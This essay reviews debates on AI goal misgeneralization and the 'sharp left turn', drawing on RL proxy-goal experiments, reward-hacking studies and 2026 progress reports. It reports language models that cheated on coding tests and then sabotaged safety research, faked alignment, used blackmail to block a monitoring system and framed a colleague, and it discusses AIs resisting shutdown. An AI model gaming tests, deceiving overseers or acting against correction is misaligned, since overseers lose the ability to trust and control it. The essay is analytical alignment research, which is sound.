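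In a third game, the closest to the human case, the agent came to pursue a means to the reward for its own sake. It earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent tended to collect every key before opening the remaining chests, though the extra keys were useless.

Pope's point about separate training runs does not apply here, because each agent was tested on the new levels without further training. Nor did information have to pass through a bottleneck like DNA. Gradient descent can therefore produce proxies without either feature of evolution. But the agents were not trained on human text, and the CoinRun remedy supports Pope's view that developers can correct a problem they foresee.

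Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such goals on a larger scale. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes. Twelve agents had a single target, and 96 were trained on one target and then on another. The researchers then offered every agent a choice between two objects, in 276 different pairings with 100 trials each. Nothing in training had determined how the agents should choose. To see whether the choices were consistent, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing $A$ over $B$ as

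$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two scores. Scores fitted on some pairs predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the pairs held back. The agents also kept valuing features of their first target after training on the second, even when the new target lacked those features. When the two targets shared a feature, the agents valued it more and learned less about whatever was new.

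Early goals thus persisted in these agents, much as Turner expects, though the agents were far too simple to steer their own training. Brown and Young also predicted the agents' preferences fairly well with a model partly inspired by theories of how animals learn associations. This modestly supports comparing training to within-lifetime learning.

### Reward hacking and broader misalignment

More recent experiments involve language models, which do learn human concepts before they learn from reward. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward through a loophole, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. The researchers told a model about some loopholes, either in its prompt or through invented documents added to its training data, then trained it on coding tasks where those loopholes worked. According to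 *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat on the tasks also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned.

When researchers reworded the training prompt to present reward hacking as acceptable, the models still hacked but no longer became misaligned more broadly. This technique is called inoculation prompting. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that either preventing the hacking or making safety training more diverse also worked.

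Jose and Stastny's own experiment is the best comparable result from 2026. They gave Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model, 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that correct solutions failed and cheating was rewarded. The models that learned to cheat eventually did so nearly every time. The researchers then measured misalignment with simulated conversations and two scenarios, one where the model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a monitoring system and another where it could frame a colleague to gain more influence. Models that cheated became more misaligned than models that never learned to cheat, while models trained with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as those that never learned to cheat.

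They also tried to instil the same message beforehand, by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking and defended that view when challenged. Yet after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its four runs had average misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without documents. The permutation test gave $p = 0.008$, or 1 in 126, the lowest value possible when comparing four runs with five. Part of the gap existed before the model learned to cheat, because the documents alone had made it do worse in the blackmail scenario, but a gap remained when the researchers left that scenario out.

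The effect varies between models. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's experiment on four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They easily produced reward hacking, but broad misalignment was inconsistent. In one run, a small model framed a colleague in 65% of trials but gave misaligned answers to only 5.5% of direct questions about its goals. Jose and Stastny note that this team found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts.

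The tests rewarded cheating, so it is not inner misalignment here. The sabotage and the framing are more relevant, because nothing in the coding tasks rewarded them. But these evaluations measure only behaviour, so they do not establish that the models have a mesa-objective.

The inoculation result fits the genome-as-code mapping better. Models cheated and earned reward with or without the reworded prompt, but what else they learned depended on what cheating meant in that context. Natural selection has no equivalent of that prompt, whereas a child can learn to bluff at cards without learning to lie to friends. The result is only partly reassuring. Pope and Carlsmith find it hopeful that AIs have human concepts early, but in these experiments the misalignment seems to have spread through the model's existing association between cheating and bad character. The documents also changed what the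 model said about cheating without changing that association in the way the researchers wanted.

### From different goals to catastrophe

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book that if training leaves AIs with goals their developers did not intend, this would lead to human extinction. Carlsmith disputes that extinction would follow. He too expects AIs built with current methods to have strange motivations, and he accepts that the future would be nearly worthless to people if a very powerful AI optimized it hard for long-term goals that were even slightly wrong. But he says developers do not need to build an AI that optimizes this way, only one that follows instructions and refuses opportunities to deceive people, resist shutdown or seize power.

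He thinks such refusals can tolerate more error because they concern actions and not the whole future. He compares this to image classifiers, which make odd mistakes no person would make but are still reliable enough for many uses. An AI with alien drives might likewise behave safely in every dangerous situation it actually meets. Whether it goes rogue would depend on how much it wants power, how content it is without power, how averse it is to the means of getting it, and how much it fears failing.

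Yudkowsky and Soares agree that an AI that accepts correction is the better near-term aim, but they expect attempts to build one to fail. The reward-hacking experiments give them some support. Training on coding problems made some models more willing to frame a colleague to gain influence, which is the kind of act Carlsmith needs an AI to refuse. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, says his argument does not solve the problem of AIs that only pretend to be aligned, or of AIs that find harmful plans their scruples don't rule out. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange drives to turn down power, and wants developers in that position to get out of it quickly.

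## Whether human history predicts a sudden jump in AI ability

Carlsmith's proposal works only if an AI keeps refusing dangerous opportunities as it becomes more capable. Soares expects these refusals to hold while the AI is weak and to fail at about the time it becomes capable enough for them to matter.

### The sharp left turn

Soares thinks some team will eventually build an AI whose abilities extend far beyond its training, and that it will master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world more or less on its own. He expects it to need no special training for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without evolution selecting them for rocket engineering.

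He imagines a company that trains AIs in video games and simulations. The AIs pursue objectives that staff describe in English, let certain characters remove them from the game, and answer moral dilemmas correctly. The staff conclude that alignment is easy. Then one AI makes the turn. It had learned in training not to convince itself that bad situations were unlikely, and this carries over, but its willingness to let people shut it down does not.

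Soares's explanation is that very different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, just as different sums about bags of apples follow the same arithmetic. An AI pushed far enough will therefore tend to develop general skill wherever it started. But those lessons don't determine what the AI uses its skill for, and nothing as strong pulls its goals toward the ones its developers intended. He also expects general skill to weaken the restraint an AI learned in training, since it will achieve more of almost any goal by staying switched on.

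In item 21 of *AGI Ruin*, on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky contrasts false beliefs with wrong goals, which supports the same conclusion. By his count in item 15, farming arrived about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year human takeoff and still didn't break people's alignment with fitness. Later, contraception and other new technology came in a quick burst, people began to reflect on themselves more, and many of the conditions that had linked their desires to fitness failed together. He expects many safeguards to fail at roughly the same time after a sharp gain in AI ability.

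Soares does not assume that the AI redesigns itself. He points out that people can't redesign their own brains, yet they far surpassed other animals on measures such as airspeed and cargo capacity. An AI that answers moral questions well would not reassure him, because he expects such results before the sharp left turn. He says he might change his mind if AIs passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, but he doesn't specify the thresholds, which makes his prediction hard to test in advance, as he more or less admits.

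### Culture as the cause of the human jump

Pope's main reply is *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, published in April 2023, which won first prize in a contest on AI worldviews run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He argues that the jump in human ability had a specific cause that AI developers have already dealt with. Other animals pass only their genes to the next generation, but humans also pass on some of what they learn, through culture. In his view, brains had been improving smoothly all along, but this mattered little until learning could build up across generations.

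He estimates the effect with a rough calculation. Suppose a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds. One person's brain then makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time natural selection takes to make one. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives in the culture, the ratio is

$$\frac{1.2\times 10^{9}}{10^{4}} = 1.2\times 10^{5}$$

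so culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genetic change.

Both inputs are guesses that Pope means to be conservative. A bigger assumption is that one update in one brain carries as much information as a generation of selection across a whole species. Pope thinks the update probably carries more. The calculation also treats everything people learn as new, although children mostly learn the same things, such as how to walk. Ability also need not grow in proportion to information.

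AI developers, Pope argues, don't waste learning on this scale. They put most of their computing power into one large training run. Each new model does start from scratch, but it uses so much more computing power than the last one that reusing the earlier work would add comparatively little. To repeat the human jump by the same mechanism, a developer would have to:

- deliberately build an obvious inner learner whose own training objective makes no mention of human values;
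- give it billions of times more optimization power than the outer process that shapes it;
- let it run without any supervision or intervention from that outer process.

Pope compares this to a car company that uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can learn nothing about safety from its explosions. He adds that researchers have tried nesting one learning process inside another, and that the results don't favour a large imbalance between the two. Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, one such method, spent 10 to 40 times more computation on its inner loop, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing nearly all of that computation.

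He still thinks AI progress could become very fast. AIs could contribute to AI research, and progress could speed up sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. Or an AI could gather its own training data, for example by running biology experiments much faster than human scientists can. He expects either route to be less abrupt than the rise of culture and easier to study beforehand.

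He also expects alignment techniques to keep working as AI ability improves. He considered eight techniques and eleven recent advances in AI ability, and foresaw no disastrous conflict between any technique and any advance. This is weak evidence about a large jump, because it was a forecast, which he urged people to test, and the advances were mostly ordinary engineering improvements. He is more worried about AIs that gather their own data, because models get their values mainly from data.

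### Was it really culture?

A critic replied in October 2023 that Pope's history is somewhere between speculative and wrong. Many animals already pass on more than genes. Parents teach, the young imitate, and beavers leave dams behind. In parts of a monkey's cortex, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey makes a hand movement and when it watches another make one, which seems like a large share to devote to learning by imitation. If animals could already pass on what they learned, and doing so was so valuable, it is odd that no earlier species had a sudden jump in ability. A commenter answered that these methods are far weaker than speech, and that imitation shows how to do something but not why it works.

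Pope's own numbers strengthen the critic's point. With 1.2 billion updates per generation, learning outpaces genetic change once more than one part in 1.2 billion of what is learned passes to the next generation. A young monkey that picks up a few techniques from its mother probably exceeds that threshold, yet monkeys had no cultural explosion, so the amount passed on can't be the whole explanation.

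The critic suggests that culture was a new kind of search, in which ideas spread and competed across many brains, leading to fire, symbolic language and specialised trade. The critic imagines a world where reciting a particular string of 128 bits casts a spell that raises fitness by 50%. Brains there could have had room for the string long before anyone found it, and ability would jump when someone did. If human history was like that, a jump doesn't require the waste that Pope describes. The critic concludes only that nobody understands the human case well enough to rule out a jump in AI ability.

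In January 2025, Byrnes argued that Pope explains only part of what progress requires. People generate ideas and pass them on, but they also select the ones that make sense and keep building on those. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics without any new data, because they can tell which ideas hold together. For this reason, and because some scientists learn far more from each experiment than others do, Byrnes rejects Pope's view that new data sets the limit on how far an AI can go.

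Byrnes judged that the AIs available to the public in January 2025 couldn't do all three of these things by themselves to any significant degree. If so, AI had yet to go through the change that mattered most in human history. He expected that change to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years.

### Whether an explained jump is still evidence

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI developments, argues in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023) that human history would still be evidence about AI even if Pope is right about culture. He imagines a history in which civilization developed steadily over millions of years and people consciously pursued genetic fitness. Anyone who learned of such a history would worry less about AI, he argues, so our actual history should make people worry more.

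Pope's answer was about probabilities. Let $G$ be the claim that general features of optimization cause sudden jumps, and let $J$ be the human jump. Then

$$\frac{P(G \mid J)}{P(\text{not } G \mid J)} = \frac{P(J \mid G)}{P(J \mid \text{not } G)} \times \frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not } G)}$$

Soares's argument works only if the human jump would have been unlikely without $G$. Pope says that culture made the jump nearly certain with or without $G$, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the jump doesn't change the odds of $G$. He adds that Mowshowitz's alternative history is close to impossible.

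The formula also covers someone who only partly believes Pope. Suppose a person is 70% confident in the cultural explanation, and thinks that if it is wrong, the jump had a 10% chance of happening without $G$. The chance of a jump without $G$ is $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.73$. If $G$ makes the jump certain, a person who initially gave $G$ a 50% probability should raise it to about 58%. With these invented figures, the human case is evidence for $G$, but much weaker than Soares needs. Mowshowitz later agreed that if the human jump was bound to happen anyway, people should discuss the mechanisms directly instead of citing the jump.

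He also disputes the three conditions. He argues that a dangerous inner learner would be just as dangerous if it arose by accident, and that an advantage much smaller than a billionfold might be enough. On supervision, he argues that natural selection has always constrained culture to some extent without keeping it aligned with fitness. Pope replied that he was listing what it would take to repeat the human mechanism, not every way an AI could go wrong. That defends the list but makes it less reassuring, since an AI could meet none of the conditions and still jump in ability for some other reason.

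Mowshowitz thinks Pope's two remaining routes are similar to culture. He compares AIs that do AI research to people working out how to teach others, and AIs that gather training data to parents preparing lessons for their children. He would count a change over a few years as sharp, since industrial civilization took centuries to develop. Pope uses "sharp left turn" only for a jump in general ability that also breaks alignment, so fast progress alone wouldn't settle their disagreement.

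### Whether alignment or ability carries further

Beren Millidge's *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) argues the opposite of Soares's claim. Millidge argues that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. For example, checking a proof is easier than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. When developers train a language model on human feedback, the part that scores its answers is often a small addition to a much larger network. Like Carlsmith, Millidge expects models to learn from ordinary text what people value. He also argues that an AI that is unsure whether something is good can assume it is bad, but that no rule this easy exists for getting things done in an uncertain world.

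Most of this concerns whether an AI can recognise what people value, and Soares doesn't doubt that it can. It remains an open question whether the AI will act on those values. Millidge admits he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in an agent. He also accepts that an agent optimizing hard against a scoring model could find outcomes the model wrongly rates as good.

The best statement of the opposing case is *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, written at the AI company Goodfire in 2026. It describes a model that has wrongly learned that answers to logarithm problems almost always begin with 2. When the model uses such an answer in code to simulate a suspension bridge, the code fails, which gives the model a reason to find the mistake. Suppose instead that training meant to make a model kind has also given it a slight desire to make people dependent on it. The model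 may notice this desire, but it will judge the desire by the values it already has, and no failed calculation will show that anything is wrong. The paper finds the same pattern in people. A student whose adrenaline spikes in a maths test tries to calm down because the reaction makes it harder to pass, but hardly anyone tries to correct a desire for sex that no longer leads to children.

This argument adds a mechanism to Yudkowsky's item 21, and it doesn't depend on a sudden jump in ability. Even if a model improved gradually, small errors in its abilities would shrink as it worked, while small errors in its goals would remain. The argument allows an exception for a model that already wanted to have the values its developers intended. Such a model would try to correct its other goals, but developers would first have to give it that desire.

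Byrnes thinks the two sides are assuming different amounts of supervision. He doesn't know how to make a super-plague but firmly opposes making one, and an AI could likewise have sound preferences about things nobody can do yet. If people check its work at each step, they can also clarify what they want as new options appear. An AI that keeps discovering things by itself repeatedly changes its own situation, and with it the meaning of its earlier goals. Millidge's argument applies well to supervised work. Byrnes expects people to build the unsupervised kind and leans toward pessimism about it, though he considers the outcome uncertain.

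### Evidence from 2026

AI models now often reason at length before they answer. A commenter on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* suggested that very long reasoning on hard problems roughly meets Pope's three conditions. Another commenter replied that developers can train a model on the content of its reasoning, whereas natural selection can't encode an animal's experiences in its genes. The model also begins each problem with its knowledge of human values intact.

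Those differences are real, but there is also an awkward similarity. What a model works out is lost when the session ends unless someone saves it or trains on it. The critic who disputed Pope's account of culture had noticed that GPT-4 would learn something in one conversation and not know it in the next. On Pope's theory, an AI that found a good way around this limit might improve quickly, but the theory gives no reason to expect its goals to change at the same time.

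Measured AI ability has risen fast without an obvious break. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June 2026 that the length of task AIs can reliably complete was doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. These figures come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that one model, Claude Mythos Preview, could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure. This growth looks more like steep acceleration than a leap, although the tests could miss a leap beyond that limit.

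Pope's research route is partly under way. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, and AI collaborated on more than 90% of its research, according to Dunya News' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). Anthropic put Claude's February share at under 1% in its September post on the pace of AI development. Both estimates rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. These shares also don't measure how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic said in an August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

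These numbers fit Pope's forecast of a feedback loop that people can watch as it develops, but they aren't evidence for or against his forecast that alignment will keep up. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic is least certain whether alignment will keep up if AIs come to improve themselves entirely. The company worries that rare cases of misalignment would compound, becoming more frequent and harder to understand. Humans would then lose control gradually, whereas Soares expects alignment to fail at the same time as ability leaps.

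AI has advanced most in mathematics since Byrnes wrote. In January 2025 he said that no AI had autonomously proved a long-standing conjecture, though he joked that this might already be out of date. AI systems have since solved long-open problems, and formal proof checkers have verified several of the solutions.

Byrnes had argued that mathematics is unusual because proof checkers can supply perfect feedback, and that the harder test is judging ideas in fields where nothing comparable exists. The proofs therefore make his remark outdated, but they don't refute his argument that AIs couldn't keep building on the ideas they selected, because what they worked out during use didn't permanently change their knowledge. He never denied that AIs could tell a plausible idea from a bad one. A solved problem doesn't show that this limit on learning has changed, or that AIs have equally good judgment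 in law or military strategy. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, reports that AIs barely seem to try on conceptual and writing tasks that are very hard to check. A model can prove a theorem equally well whatever its goals are, so the proofs are no evidence that alignment either survived or failed.

Direct tests of how far alignment training generalizes give mixed results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* trained a model on documents about either aligned or misaligned AIs. The choice of documents affected the model's behaviour in situations similar to those in the documents, but the effect shrank in less similar situations and was not substantial in realistic chat and agent tests. In another experiment, OpenAI researchers added a small amount of training in beneficial traits, such as concern for human welfare, to a model's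 ordinary reinforcement learning. The model improved on dozens of other tests, including tests for deception and reward hacking.

The first result favours Millidge's critics and the second favours Millidge, which suggests that how developers train for alignment matters a great deal. Neither experiment followed a model through a large gain in ability. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* notes that people could still understand what the models of its time were doing by reviewing it directly. Soares's prediction is about AIs that people can no longer understand this way.
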